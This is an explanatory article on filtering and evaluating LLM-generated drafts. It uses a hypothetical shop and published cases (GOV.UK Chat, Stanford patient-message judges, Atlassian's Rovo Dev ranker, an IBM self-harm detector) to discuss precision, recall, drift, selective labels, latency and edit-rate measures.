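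Detectors are difficult to compare. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) does not directly compare its detector with other recent ones, because they differ in training data, test settings and metrics. The labels used to score detectors can also be wrong. Yu and colleagues describe a project in which two annotators independently rechecked 408 RAGTruth replies and raised the number of labelled errors from 86 to 865. Under the original labels, a detector that found one of the unlabelled errors would have been scored as raising a false alarm.

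### One verdict or several?

A single overall verdict matches the decision the shop has to make about each draft, and the shop has only one threshold to set. It can also cover faults that nobody thought to list. Suppose a draft correctly and politely says that customers have 30 days to return opened headphones, but doesn't mention that this customer bought the headphones five weeks ago and is too late. Separate checks for truth, relevance and tone might all pass the draft, but a careful reviewer would reject it.

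Separate checks give the shop a reason for each block, which helps it choose a fallback. If the draft contradicts the policy, the generator can try again with the relevant passage in its prompt. If the draft is rude, an agent may only need to change a sentence. The shop can also set a strict threshold for false promises and a looser one for slightly irrelevant replies. When the returns policy changes, the shop only needs to retest the checks that depend on it.

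IBM, for example, tuned one check separately from the others. Users of its internal prompting lab found that the detector for implicit hate flagged too much innocent text. Achintalwar and colleagues generated extra training data to correct this, without having to retrain the detectors for explicit hate and stigma.

Many systems are a mixture. Niknazar, Haley and colleagues (2024) describe one for an American school platform in *Building a Domain-specific Guardrail Model in Production*. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a 2023 language model, to label a text appropriate or inappropriate and to score it on 16 attributes, including violence, religion and politics. The training topics included racist ideologies (unsafe), divorce ("controversial or irrelevant") and recycling (safe). "Irrelevant" here meant unsuitable for an elementary classroom, whether or not the text answered a question. The model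 has no source to check the text against, so it would presumably pass a false statement about recycling.

The attribute scores only partly explain the verdict. One example is the question of whether everyone who practises certain religions is an extremist. The model labelled it inappropriate and scored it 1 for religion but only 0.2 for derogatory content. A harmless question about a religious festival would probably also score highly for religion.

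Explanations also take time to generate. Niknazar and colleagues wanted the model to respond to at least half of shorter texts within a second, so they shortened its instructions and had it write the scores in a compact code. The model then caught 74.2% of inappropriate text, down from 80.8%, and wrongly flagged 6.4% of appropriate text, down from 7.6%. The percentages suggest that the test included only 120 inappropriate texts, in which case the model missed eight more than before.

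*GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, updated in April 2026, describes how GOV.UK Chat uses one call to a language model to check each answer against several numbered rules. The rules cover matters such as personal information, illegal activity and political rhetoric. A result of "3, 4" means that the answer broke rules 3 and 4. A separate step checks the user's question for attempts to manipulate the chatbot.

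In 2024, the team considered making a separate call for each rule. According to *Output guardrails*, separate calls would have been more transparent and flexible, but slower and more expensive. The team recognised that one long prompt might fail because of its complexity, but the single call was accurate in tests. Developers can still find out which rule an answer broke, although the team initially chose to show users one general message.

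GOV.UK Chat handles truth and relevance mostly outside its live output check. Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes a model that sorts questions before the chatbot answers, and instructions to base answers only on GOV.UK guidance. The team evaluates the system on six criteria, including relevance, factual accuracy, completeness and groundedness (whether answers strictly follow the retrieved guidance). The live output check is narrower, covering advice, language, tone and quality, according to *GOV.UK Chat*, a transparency record published in October 2025 by DSIT, the British technology department.

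None of these documents describes a live check of every claim against its source page. GOV.UK Chat gives users links to its sources and asks them to verify the answer. Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that accuracy, as judged by experts and automated tools, rose from 76% to 90%. Rules about tone and political rhetoric wouldn't catch most of the remaining errors.

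### How errors add up

If a draft must pass every check, each new check is another chance to block an acceptable one. If each check passes 95% of acceptable drafts and their mistakes are independent, three checks together would pass about 86% (0.95³), six would pass 74%, and ten would pass 60%. To keep overall recall at 95%, each of three checks would have to pass 98.3% of acceptable drafts, and each of six would have to pass 99.1%.

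In practice, mistakes are rarely independent. Overall recall would stay at 95% if all three checks wrongly blocked the same drafts, and would fall to 85% if each wrongly blocked different ones. The shop therefore has to test the checks together.

Adding checks increases false blocks faster than it reduces false passes, because each check mainly catches one kind of fault. Suppose 180 of the shop's 300 unacceptable drafts are false, 80 are irrelevant and 40 are inappropriate, and each has only one of these faults. Suppose also that each check catches 80% of the drafts with the fault it looks for and blocks 5% of all other drafts by chance.

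| Checks in use | Acceptable drafts passed | Unacceptable drafts passed | Delivered precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 700 | 300 | 70.0% |
| Truth | 665 | 150 | 81.6% |
| Truth and relevance | 632 | 86 | 88.1% |
| Truth, relevance and appropriateness | 600 | 54 | 91.7% |

The truth check removes 150 bad drafts and 35 good ones. The appropriateness check removes about 31 bad drafts and 32 good ones, because so few inappropriate drafts are left. It may still be worth having if those drafts are insulting enough to lose customers. Otherwise, the shop could set the check to pass a larger share of good drafts, or run it only on drafts about sensitive subjects.

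A single classifier avoids this build-up of false blocks because it makes one decision with one threshold. However, it might score well overall while missing most inappropriate drafts, since they make up only 4% of the total. The shop should use reviewers' reasons for rejecting drafts to measure the classifier's recall for each fault.

### Stanford's patient messages

In medicine, the list of possible faults can be very long. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, studied replies that a language model had drafted for clinicians at Stanford Health Care. They used prompted LLM judges instead of training a classifier, and ran them on past messages, so the judges didn't block any drafts from reaching clinicians or patients.

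The team first needed a list of errors. Physicians and researchers proposed 37 error codes, and an OpenAI model, o3-mini, applied them to 1,000 messages and suggested 13 more. After a physician reorganised the list and worked through another 100 examples, it had 59 codes in five broad domains. The codes ranged from a wrong name in the greeting to a failure to tell the patient to seek urgent care.

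The judges first decided whether a draft contained an error and explained why, then chose codes from the list. The baseline judge received the patient's message, the draft and details from the patient's record. The enhanced judge also received up to five similar past messages with the clinicians' replies. To find these, the software looked for messages to the same physician, department and specialty, then ranked them by similarity.

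Chen and colleagues ran both judges on 1,570 messages. The baseline judge flagged 350 and the enhanced judge 307. One physician then independently coded 100 of the messages as a standard for comparison.

| | Physician | Baseline judge | Enhanced judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages with an error | 57 | 43 | 36 |
| Clinical reasoning errors | 54 | 43 | 36 |
| Communication errors | 16 | 37 | 32 |
| Codes assigned | 102 | 132 | 134 |
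| Codes matching the physician's | | 30 | 59 |
| Precision for codes | | 23% | 44% |
| Recall for codes | | 29% | 58% |
| F1 for codes | | 0.256 | 0.500 |

The past replies nearly doubled the number of correct codes, but the total number of codes hardly changed. They helped less with the broad domains, where F1 rose from 0.515 to 0.618. This may be because the judge could already recognise a clinical problem but needed local examples to identify the particular mistake.

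The judges flagged too many problems with communication and too few with clinical reasoning. They often labeled instructions ambiguous or conflicting when the physician considered them clear. They also missed many breaches of the clinics' working procedures. Chen and colleagues note that staff know some of these procedures but have never written them down, so no document could have supplied them to the judge. Even when the past replies showed how a procedure worked, the enhanced judge sometimes missed the breach.

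The enhanced judge had a higher F1 and was better at naming errors, but it may have been worse at deciding which drafts to block. A filter only has to recognise that a draft has a fault. The physician found faults in 57 drafts and the enhanced judge flagged only 36, so it missed at least 21 faulty drafts. The baseline judge missed at least 14.

Accuracy would be even more misleading, because most codes don't apply to a given message. The baseline judge was 95% accurate on individual codes but found fewer than a third of the errors.

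The sample was meant to include equal numbers of flagged and unflagged messages, although the judges flagged only about a fifth of the full set, so the physician's 57% is not an estimate of how often Stanford's drafts contained errors. Only one physician reviewed the sample, so there is no way to know how much another would have disagreed.

Chen and colleagues also compared the drafts that clinicians had used with those they hadn't. The enhanced judge found 36 errors in the 132 used drafts, or 0.27 per draft, and 989 errors in the 1,438 unused ones, or 0.69 per draft. Incomplete answers, lack of empathy, wrong names and information from the wrong patient, all of which a clinician could spot quickly, were less common in the used drafts.

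Some clinical errors were slightly more common in the used drafts: failure to escalate care by 1.1 percentage points, incorrect use of clinical guidelines by 0.9 points, and missing advice about when to seek further help by 0.4 points. This fits Chen and colleagues' expectation that subtle errors would slip past busy clinicians. But with only 36 errors in the used drafts, differences this small could come from one or two messages. The counts also come from the enhanced judge, and the physician's review found that it made many mistakes.

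### Which checks are worth keeping?

A check that works well alone may add little when combined with others. *Do Your Guardrails Even Guard?* (Das Antar, Huan and Banovic, 2025) proposes a statistical method for estimating what each guardrail contributes. Its guardrails are instructions in the generator's prompt, such as "do not consider the applicant's name", so they change what the model writes instead of filtering it afterwards. The same question of overlap applies to output checks.

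The method gives each guardrail a probability of being switched on, initially centred on 0.5. It then repeats four steps:

1. Propose a new set of probabilities.
2. Use them to switch guardrails on or off at random, and collect the model's answers.
3. Compare the distribution of those answers with the distribution of the experts' answers.
4. Accept or reject the proposal, favouring proposals that bring the two distributions closer together.

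After thousands of rounds, a guardrail appears to help if its average probability is well above 0.5, and appears to be harmful or redundant if it is well below 0.5. Seven guardrails can be combined in 2⁷, or 128, ways. Das Antar and colleagues had 4,870 résumés, so testing every combination on every résumé would have taken 623,360 calls to the language model. They trained a small neural network to imitate the model's answers and used it for most of the tests.

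The task was to predict whether professional evaluators had rated a résumé as high or low quality. Two guardrails based on experts' opinions had average probabilities of 0.54 and 0.58 when tested together. When Das Antar and colleagues added a third, based on research findings, its probability was 0.64 and those of the other two fell to 0.38 and 0.36. The third guardrail largely overlapped with the other two, so they were no longer useful. The method also gave a low probability to a deliberately bad guardrail that treated gaps in employment as a strength.

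| Guardrails in use | F1, résumé quality | F1, reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Best fixed combination | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Random choice using the estimated probabilities | 0.71 | 0.66 |

Surprisingly, the random choice scored higher than the best fixed combination. The random choice doesn't depend on what is in a résumé, so its expected score on the same data can't be higher than the best combination's. The difference may be luck, or the search may not have found the best combination.

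Another weakness is that the method compares only the overall proportions of "high" and "low" answers, so a model that rated the right number of résumés as high would match perfectly even if it chose the wrong ones.

The shop has an easier problem, because its output checks don't change the drafts. It can run all three checks once on a labelled sample, store the results and calculate precision and recall for all eight combinations. For each check, it can then count the bad drafts that only that check catches and the good drafts that only that check blocks. A longer list like Stanford's would need a very large sample, because many of the 59 errors are rare.

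## Does the filter keep working after deployment?

A filter works only while the text it judges resembles the text it was trained on. That resemblance fades as the electronics shop adds products, changes its returns policy and replaces its text generator. Engineers call such changes drift. The classifier will still return scores between 0 and 1, so the shop can't tell from the scores alone that they have become unreliable.

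### Atlassian's comment ranker

Atlassian makes software for programmers, including Bitbucket, where they store code and review each other's proposed changes, known as pull requests. Its AI reviewer, Rovo Dev, reads a pull request and posts comments on particular lines. Tantithamthavorn, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *RovoDev Code Reviewer*, describe the version that Atlassian's own engineers used, which had three stages:

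1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, wrote comments based on the code change, its description and the linked work ticket.
2. GPT-4o mini, acting as an LLM judge, removed comments that did not fit the code.
3. A fine-tuned ModernBERT, a recent encoder, removed comments that were unlikely to lead to a change in the code.

The third stage, which Atlassian calls the comment ranker, is an acceptability classifier trained on programmers' behaviour instead of expert verdicts. A comment counted as good if the programmer later changed the line it referred to. Engineers rarely clicked the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, but every posted comment produced a behavioural label automatically. These labels are imperfect because a programmer can change a line without fixing the fault. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (Alenezi, 2026) found that, in simulated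 code histories, a similar rule marked 72.9% of remaining faults as resolved.

The ranker takes only the comment as input, not the code. It can learn that "Good job!" rarely leads to a change, but it can't check whether a confident remark about a bug is right, which is the judge's task. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues removed each check in turn and measured how often Rovo Dev's comments matched those of human reviewers. Removing the judge made little difference, while removing the ranker lowered the match rate much more. The size of that drop is unclear because they report that the ranker adds 15 percentage points to the match rate, but also that only 4% of the full system's comments matched.

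Atlassian trained the first ranker on about 10,000 comments from a limited number of code repositories. Around 40% of the comments it passed led to a code change, a figure the company calls the code resolution rate. When Atlassian extended Rovo Dev to all its repositories, the rate fell to about 33%. The company then retrained the ranker on about 53,000 comments, including many from the new repositories, and the rate returned to about 40%.

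Atlassian attributes the fall to the narrow training data, and the recovery supports that. But the rate could also have fallen without the ranker becoming less accurate. If 30% of unfiltered comments led to a change in the original repositories and only 24% did in the wider set, a resolution rate of 40% would drop to 33% even with the ranker's error rates unchanged. A larger share of design comments would also lower the overall rate. Atlassian's *What is Rovo Dev Code Reviews?* gives resolution rates of 36% to 43% for comments on readability, bugs and maintainability, and says that programmers were less likely to resolve comments on design.

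Replacing the generator caused fewer problems. The ranker was trained only on GPT-4o's comments, yet the resolution rate stayed steady when Atlassian switched to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both overall and within categories such as bugs and readability. Atlassian concludes that the ranker's performance depends little on which model wrote the comments. That may be true, but better comments from the new model could also have offset a drop in the ranker's accuracy. Labelling a sample of each model's comments before filtering would have distinguished the two explanations.

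Atlassian's published resolution rates also differ. Its blog post on the ranker gives 40% to 45%, close to a human benchmark of about 45%. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues report 38.70% for Rovo Dev and 44.45% for human comments. Their abstract presents the 38.70% as a finding from a year of use, but both figures cover only July 10 to 15, 2025. The paper requires a change in the next commit (the next saved batch of edits), while the blog post accepts a change at any point after the comment, which would tend to give a higher rate. The blog post doesn't date its range, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the definition and how much from the week chosen.

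### How much of the benefit came from the filter?

Atlassian has published several measures of Rovo Dev's success, and most of them concern the whole product.

| Result | Comparison | Randomised? |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to merge 30.8% shorter | Pull requests with and without Rovo Dev comments | No |
| Time to merge 45% shorter at Atlassian, 32% shorter for customers | Before and after adoption | No |
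| 19% more pull requests merged | Repositories that adopted Rovo Dev and similar ones that did not | No |
| Resolution rate of 41.90% instead of 31.92% | Reviews with and without information from similar past work | Only in part, it seems |
| Choice of the ranker's threshold | Different thresholds in live use | Yes, but without published results |

None of these results isolates the ranker's effect. That would take an experiment that posted filtered comments on some pull requests and unfiltered comments on others, and recorded engineers' reactions to both. Atlassian says the ranker helped raise the resolution rate to between 40% and 45% while the number of comments posted stayed about the same, but it gives no starting rate, so the size of the gain is unknown.

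The 30.8% figure comes from comparing median times of 14.35 hours for pull requests with Rovo Dev comments and 20.73 hours for those without. The two groups may have differed in other ways, such as the size of the change or the team responsible, so Tantithamthavorn and colleagues also looked at trends over the 52 weeks before the wide release and the 24 weeks after it. Merging became significantly faster, but this analysis had no comparison group, so other changes at Atlassian in those months could have contributed.

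Atlassian says in *Reimagining software development around an AI-native SDLC* that it could not randomly assign teams to use Rovo Dev, so it matched adopters with similar non-adopters. This is better than a simple before-and-after comparison, but a team that adopts an AI reviewer may be about to speed up for other reasons.

Google did randomise which developers got its automated reviewer, giving it to about half of them in July 2023. *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (2024) reports no significant change in the length of reviews, the time developers spent on them or the number of exchanges between author and reviewer, though coding became slightly faster. This result makes Atlassian's 30.8% less convincing but doesn't refute it, because Google's tool was different and is now old.

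Atlassian's *Code Reviewer already knew the rules. We gave it history* describes the newest experiment, from March 2026. The experiment used 15,616 reviews of customers' code to test whether the generator wrote better comments when it could see similar past changes and the discussion of them. The control group had 7,777 reviews, almost exactly half, and the group with both kinds of information had only 875. These group sizes suggest that Atlassian split the reviews at random and then sorted the test half by what information the software could find. If so, the control group's 31.92% covers pull requests of every kind, while the 41.90% for the group with both kinds of information covers only those with a close precedent, which may be easier to review.

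### A self-harm detector outside its training data

Atlassian's ranker moved from some of the company's repositories to the rest. The change was much bigger for a classifier at IBM. *Challenges and Remedies of Domain-Specific Classifiers as LLM Guardrails* (Zhang and Ren, 2025) describes this classifier, which detects text about self-harm and was trained on 40,000 Reddit posts. Posts from a forum about suicide counted as self-harm, and posts from a forum for teenagers did not. On held-back Reddit posts, the detector had a precision of 98.1% and a recall of 96.0%, with self-harm as the positive class.

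Zhang and Ren then tested it on 20,000 prompts and replies from IBM's internal logs, keeping only items on which all five annotators agreed. Precision fell to 30.2% and recall to 36.0%. The published percentages imply that 89 of the 20,000 texts concerned self-harm, and that the detector caught 32 of them and raised 74 false alarms. Its accuracy was still 99.35%, slightly below the 99.56% that a detector flagging nothing would have had.

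Most of the fall in precision would have happened even without drift, because fewer than one in 200 of the logged texts concerned self-harm, compared with about half of the Reddit posts. With the same error rates as on Reddit, the detector's precision on the logs would have been only about 20%. Its false alarm rate improved, from 1.77% of harmless texts to 0.37%. The fall in recall is better evidence of drift, because recall doesn't depend on how common self-harm is.

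Zhang and Ren proposed two causes: machines write differently from people, and users of language models discuss far more subjects than the two Reddit forums cover. They mention five experiments without numbering them. These appear to be the test on deployment data, two studies of paraphrased posts and two retrained detectors.

For the first cause, the researchers had a small language model paraphrase the Reddit test posts. Recall fell from 96.0% to 69.9%, while precision hardly changed. More than 98% of the paraphrases scored above 0.8 out of 1 for similarity in meaning to the original post. Zhang and Ren conclude that the paraphrases kept the meaning and that the machine's style caused the errors. But one of their printed pairs scores 0.91 even though the paraphrase leaves out the writer's remark about feeling alone. The classifier may have missed some posts because their paraphrases lost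 the words that showed distress.

For the second cause, they ran the original detector on the logs, had people check what it flagged, and collected the false alarms. They then trained one new detector on three classes (self-harm posts, teenagers' posts and these false alarms) and another on just the self-harm posts and the false alarms.

| Detector | Self-harm texts caught, of 89 | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
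|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32 | 74 | 30.2% | 36.0% |
| Three classes | 83 | 18 | 82.2% | 93.3% |
| Two classes | 85 | 28 | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Both remedies worked very well on this test, perhaps suspiciously well. Adding harmless examples should reduce a detector's false alarms, but it is hard to see why it would also more than double recall. The new training examples came from the same logs as the benchmark, and Zhang and Ren don't describe keeping the two separate. The results for models' answers alone, which matter most for an output filter, are also hard to interpret because, judging by the percentages, the test included 16 answers about self-harm for the original detector but only six for the new ones. On two public benchmarks, the retrained detectors had low precision and recall, which Zhang and Ren blame on poor labels and too few self-harm cases.

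The advice to retrain on a deployed filter's own mistakes seems sound even if the improvement was smaller than reported, but following it can require a lot of logged text. Filling a third of the 40,000 training examples with false alarms would take about 13,000 of them. At the original detector's false-alarm rate, finding that many would mean running it on more than 3 million logged texts.

### Blocked outputs have no labels

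If Atlassian doesn't post a comment, it can't see whether a programmer would have acted on it. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. A bank faces it too, because it never learns whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid their loans.

Retraining makes the problem worse. Atlassian collected most of the 53,000 comments for its second ranker while the first was in use, so the second must have learned largely from comments that the first had passed. If the first wrongly blocked some useful type of comment, the second would have seen few examples of it and might block it too. The resolution rate wouldn't reveal the mistake, since it covers only posted comments.

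Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove with a small example that this can go as wrong as the model allows. Translated to the shop, suppose 10% of drafts contain a link, 90% don't, and all of them are acceptable. The classifier has a single adjustable number, θ, which can range from 0 to 5:

score with a link = 1 / (1 + e^−θ)

score without a link = 1 / (1 + e^θ)

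The shop passes drafts that score at least 0.5. If it had labels for every draft, training would set θ to 0, because a higher θ raises the scores of the few drafts with links but lowers the scores of the many without. Every draft would then score 0.5 and pass. But if θ starts slightly above 0, only drafts with links pass and get labels, and all those labels are "acceptable". Retraining therefore raises θ to 5, so drafts with links score 0.993 and the others 0.007. The filter now blocks 90% of the drafts, even though all the blocked drafts are good, and every label the shop collects matches the classifier's prediction.

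A real classifier has millions of adjustable numbers and needn't lower the score of one kind of draft to raise another's, so this is a worst case. Valdrighi and colleagues propose training on the rejected cases too, by assuming the worst within a plausible range for each missing label. In a simulation of lending, this worked almost as well as training with every label. The shop would still need a way to determine the plausible range.

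Unless some blocked drafts are labelled, the filter's mistaken rejections go unnoticed. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) describes the same problem in systems where a fast component acts as a gate, deciding which actions a slower one carries out. The gate "censors its own training data". Choosing randomly among the actions that pass doesn't solve this, because blocked actions still have no chance of being tried. The paper recommends auditing blocked actions at a known rate that doesn't depend on their scores.

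### Auditing both piles

The shop could apply this advice by having reviewers label a random sample of passed drafts and a random sample of blocked ones. Take the shop's original filter, which passed 600 of 1,000 drafts and blocked 400. With 200 drafts from each pile, a typical result would be:

| | Drafts | Sampled | Acceptable in sample | Estimated acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 600 | 200 | 190 | 570 |
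| Blocked | 400 | 200 | 65 | 130 |

The shop can estimate delivered precision from the passed sample alone, but it needs both samples to estimate recall. It has to scale each sample up to the size of its pile before combining them. Pooling the 400 labels without scaling would put the acceptable share of all drafts at 64%, when the actual share is 70%. The shop also has to apply this scaling if it adds audited drafts to its training data.

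Reviewers can label blocked drafts privately, so this audit exposes no customer to a bad reply. Collecting behavioural labels is riskier because people have to see the blocked output before they can act on it. An organisation that relies on these labels could release a random 5% of what the filter blocks. For the shop, that would mean 20 extra drafts per 1,000, of which 13 or 14 would be unacceptable. That is tolerable if support agents read every draft, but probably not if drafts go straight to customers.

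Small audits often miss moderate changes. Suppose reviewers check 100 passed drafts a week and raise an alarm if ten or more are unacceptable. If delivered precision stays at 95%, the alarm will go off by chance in about 3% of weeks. If precision falls to 90%, it will go off in only about 55% of weeks, so the problem could easily go unnoticed for two weeks. Rare faults are even harder to detect. A random sample of 200 texts from IBM's logs would contain, on average, fewer than one about self-harm. To catch such faults, reviewers need to sample high-risk texts more heavily and correct for the oversampling afterwards, while still checking some texts at random. Zhang and Ren's reviewers looked for new training examples only among texts the detector had flagged, which can reveal false alarms but not missed cases.

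Between audits, the shop can track measures that need no labels, such as the pass rate, the spread of scores and the length of drafts. If the pass rate drops from 60% to 45% on the day a new generator goes live, the new drafts might be worse, or the classifier might be giving them lower scores because of their style. The shop would need to label some of the new drafts to find out which.

### When to retrain

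Atlassian retrains its ranker regularly because the generator changes and the supply of user data grows, but it doesn't publish a fixed interval. A fixed schedule is easy to administer, but Atlassian's resolution rate fell after a specific event, the extension to new repositories. The company could have labelled a sample of comments from those repositories first. The shop could run a similar check before it changes its generator, starts selling a new type of product or offers the service in another country.

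Retraining on old labels can make the filter worse if the standard has changed. If the returns limit changes, for example, someone has to relabel or delete the drafts judged by the old limit before the shop retrains. The shop should then compare the old and new classifiers on recent audited drafts, not on the original test set. IBM's detector would have scored 97% on Reddit posts no matter how badly it was doing on the logs. The shop also needs to set the threshold again, because a score of 0.7 from the new classifier may not mean the same thing as 0.7 from the old one.

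### How long a check takes

Monitoring should also cover speed, since a slow filter can spoil a product even when it classifies outputs correctly. *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues at Enkrypt AI, 2025) compared several types of guardrails. The averages below come from its tests on mostly harmless requests.

| Type of guardrail | Seconds per check |
|---|---|
| Small classifiers | 0.04–0.08 |
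| Commercial moderation services | 0.05–0.36 |
| Open guardrails built on language models | 1.0–3.7 |
| Prompted language models, short instructions | 0.6–2.2 |
| Prompted language models, written reasoning | 1.8–8.9 |

Enkrypt AI made the fastest classifier and sells the fastest service, so its rankings call for some caution, but the speed gap between small classifiers and reasoning models is too large to be in doubt. Written reasoning improved accuracy on most of the tests with real attacks, but on harmless requests that look harmful, all four prompted models had lower F1 scores with it than with short instructions.

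These models are now old, but the gap remains. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports that a guardrail that returns only a label takes 68 milliseconds, while one that reasons first takes about 10 seconds. The faster one was also more accurate on models' replies. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026), Na trained guardrails on the same data with and without reasoning and found that reasoning did not improve accuracy, but notes that current benchmarks may be too easy for reasoning to help. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) reports that, excluding network time, a system in commercial use takes a median of 19 to 25 milliseconds per check and finishes nine in ten checks within about 61 milliseconds.

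The delay a user notices also depends on when the check runs. *SentGuard* (2026) sets out the arithmetic for a reply of N tokens in M sentences, written at v tokens per second, with a check that takes D seconds:

one check at the end: N/v + D

a pause to check each sentence: N/v + M × D

The paper's average reply has 160 tokens in 16 short sentences, and its average check takes 36 milliseconds. If the generator writes 50 tokens per second, the reply takes 3.24 seconds with a single check at the end and 3.78 seconds with a pause to check each sentence. Checking each sentence while the generator writes the next brings the total back to 3.24 seconds, and the user can start reading after about a quarter of a second. With a judge that takes 2 seconds per check, pausing after every sentence would bring the total to 35 seconds.

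When an acceptability filter checks a reply sentence by sentence, the user may already have read three sentences when the fourth fails. Some faults, such as never answering the question, appear only once the reply is complete. The shop can check each draft whole because its drafts wait for an agent anyway. Atlassian has even more time for checking. It says its engineers used to wait 18 hours on average for the first comment on a pull request.

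When a system retries after a block, how often the classifier blocks matters more than how fast it runs. Generating a second draft at the speed above adds 3.2 seconds, nearly 90 times as long as the check that rejected the first. Limits set for speed can also block text for reasons unrelated to quality. *Persona Guardrail* rejects any prompt above a maximum length without checking it, which affected 2.1% of traffic. If the shop set a similar limit, it would need to count those rejections separately, or a run of long drafts could look like the generator getting worse.

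## What share of outputs is used without editing?

The electronics shop can calculate the usable share from reviewers' verdicts, or the unedited share from its logs:

usable share = drafts that reviewers would use without editing / drafts reviewed

unedited share = drafts that people sent or kept without editing / drafts counted

Recent studies report unedited shares from 15% to 74%. Much of the variation comes from how researchers define an edit and which drafts they count. A draft that reviewers rate as acceptable may also still need editing. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* reports that several studies of replies to patients rated a draft's usefulness or acceptability by whether clinicians believed they could send it directly, start from it, or use it to improve their own reply. Only the drafts they could send directly count as usable without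 editing.

### Measuring an edit

Many of these measures come from machine translation, where researchers study post-editing, the work of correcting a machine's translation. Snover, Dorr and colleagues (2006), in *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation*, defined the Translation Edit Rate (TER):

TER = number of edits / average number of words in the reference translations

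An edit inserts, deletes or replaces one word, or moves a run of words to another place. In one example, a machine translation needed four edits to match a 13-word reference, for a TER of 31%. The translation was fluent and left out only the word "American", but it was phrased differently from the reference.

To avoid penalising harmless differences like these, Snover and colleagues had people correct the machine's output and counted the edits needed to reach the corrected version. On 100 Arabic sentences translated by two systems, this lowered the average edit rate from 49.6% to 33.5%. They had coached the editors to change as little as possible, and warn that the rate would otherwise be much higher. The shop's agents haven't been coached this way, so some will rewrite sentences that were already good.

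The amount of editing also depends on who does it. In *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026) had two groups correct the same 24 French translations of research abstracts, which averaged 175 words. The versions corrected by translators and linguists averaged 177 words. Those corrected by subject experts, who were encouraged to edit translations of their own papers, averaged 196.

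Suppose the shop's headphone draft is 40 words and 220 characters long, and an agent changes only "60 days" to "30 days". The table shows that correction under five common measures.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zero edits | Edit distance is 0 | Fails |
| Edits below a limit | Edit distance is at most 2 characters | Passes |
| Edit ratio | Edit distance / characters in the draft | 1/220, or 0.5% |
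| Share of words changed | Word edits / words in the draft | 1/40, or 2.5% |
| Similarity above a cut-off | BLEU is above 0.9 | 0.93, passes |

Only the first measure treats the draft as unusable, although it made a false promise to a customer.

BLEU, another measure from machine translation, compares two texts by the single words and the runs of two, three and four words that they share. One changed word in the middle of a text spoils one single word, two pairs, three triples and four runs of four. The standard score is the geometric mean of the four shares that remain:

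40-word draft: (39/40 × 37/39 × 35/38 × 33/37)^(1/4) ≈ 0.93

20-word draft: (19/20 × 17/19 × 15/18 × 13/17)^(1/4) ≈ 0.86

With a cut-off of 0.9, the same one-word correction is therefore minor in the longer draft and substantial in the shorter one.

The share of words changed depends on which text's length is the denominator. If an agent cuts 30 words from a 50-word draft, the edits equal 60% of the draft but 150% of the 20-word reply. Snover and colleagues left the corrected text out of their denominator because "crafty annotators" could otherwise have improved the score by writing long corrections. Similarity also depends on the denominator. *Structure for Reading, Prose for Writing* (Yu, Mathew and Wang, 2026) examined a contract bid that a person had written from a machine's draft. 7.9% of the draft's text survived, but 20.5% of the person's text matched the draft. Both figures can be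 right if the draft was about 2.6 times as long as the person's text.

Texts written independently also rarely have a similarity score of zero. Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, studied an assistant that drafts reports on security alerts at a university. When analysts ignored the draft and wrote their own report, the two still had a median similarity of 51%, because both named the same computers and addresses.

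*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* measures content instead of wording. It splits a clinician's own reply into sentences, and a fine-tuned language model looks for matching content in the machine's draft. Content missing from the draft counts as an expected addition, and any unmatched remainder of the draft as an expected deletion. If P is the share of the draft that could stay and R is the share of the clinician's content that the draft already covers, the score is:

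F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Differences in phrasing don't lower this score. Developers can also calculate it before anyone uses the system, because it requires only a clinician's reply to the same message.

None of these measures captures all the work of editing. *Time Is Effort* (2025) describes research on technical effort (the changes themselves), temporal effort (the time they take) and cognitive effort. Changing 60 to 30 takes one or two keystrokes, but the agent may first spend a minute finding the returns policy.

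### Which drafts count?

Suppose the shop receives 1,000 requests in a week and its filter passes 600 drafts. Agents open 480 of these and base their replies on 400. They send 240 without edits and another 24 after changing only one or two characters. Including these, they change at most 10% of the words in 320 drafts and keep at least 10% of the text in 380.

| What the shop counts | Of 1,000 requests | Of 600 drafts shown | Of 480 drafts opened | Of 400 drafts used |
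|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits (240) | 24% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| At most two characters changed (264) | 26% | 44% | 55% | 66% |
| At most 10% of words changed (320) | 32% | 53% | 67% | 80% |
| At least 10% of text kept (380) | 38% | 63% | 79% | 95% |

The shop could truthfully report any figure from 24% to 95%. The first column shows how much of the whole workload the drafts cover, so it resembles yield per request. The second resembles delivered precision. The third leaves out drafts that agents never opened, which is fair if the agents were busy but misleading if they could tell from a preview that the draft was bad.

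The percentage in the last column can rise when the generator gets worse. Suppose agents use 400 drafts, 240 of them (60%) without editing. If 100 of the drafts they edit become so poor that they discard them instead, agents use only 300 drafts, and the 240 unedited ones make up 80%.

The log can also be wrong. If an agent copies a draft into another window and sends it from there, the software may record it as unused, and an automatic signature can make an untouched draft look edited. The shop should store the exact text it showed the agent and remove signatures and formatting before comparing it with the message the agent sent.

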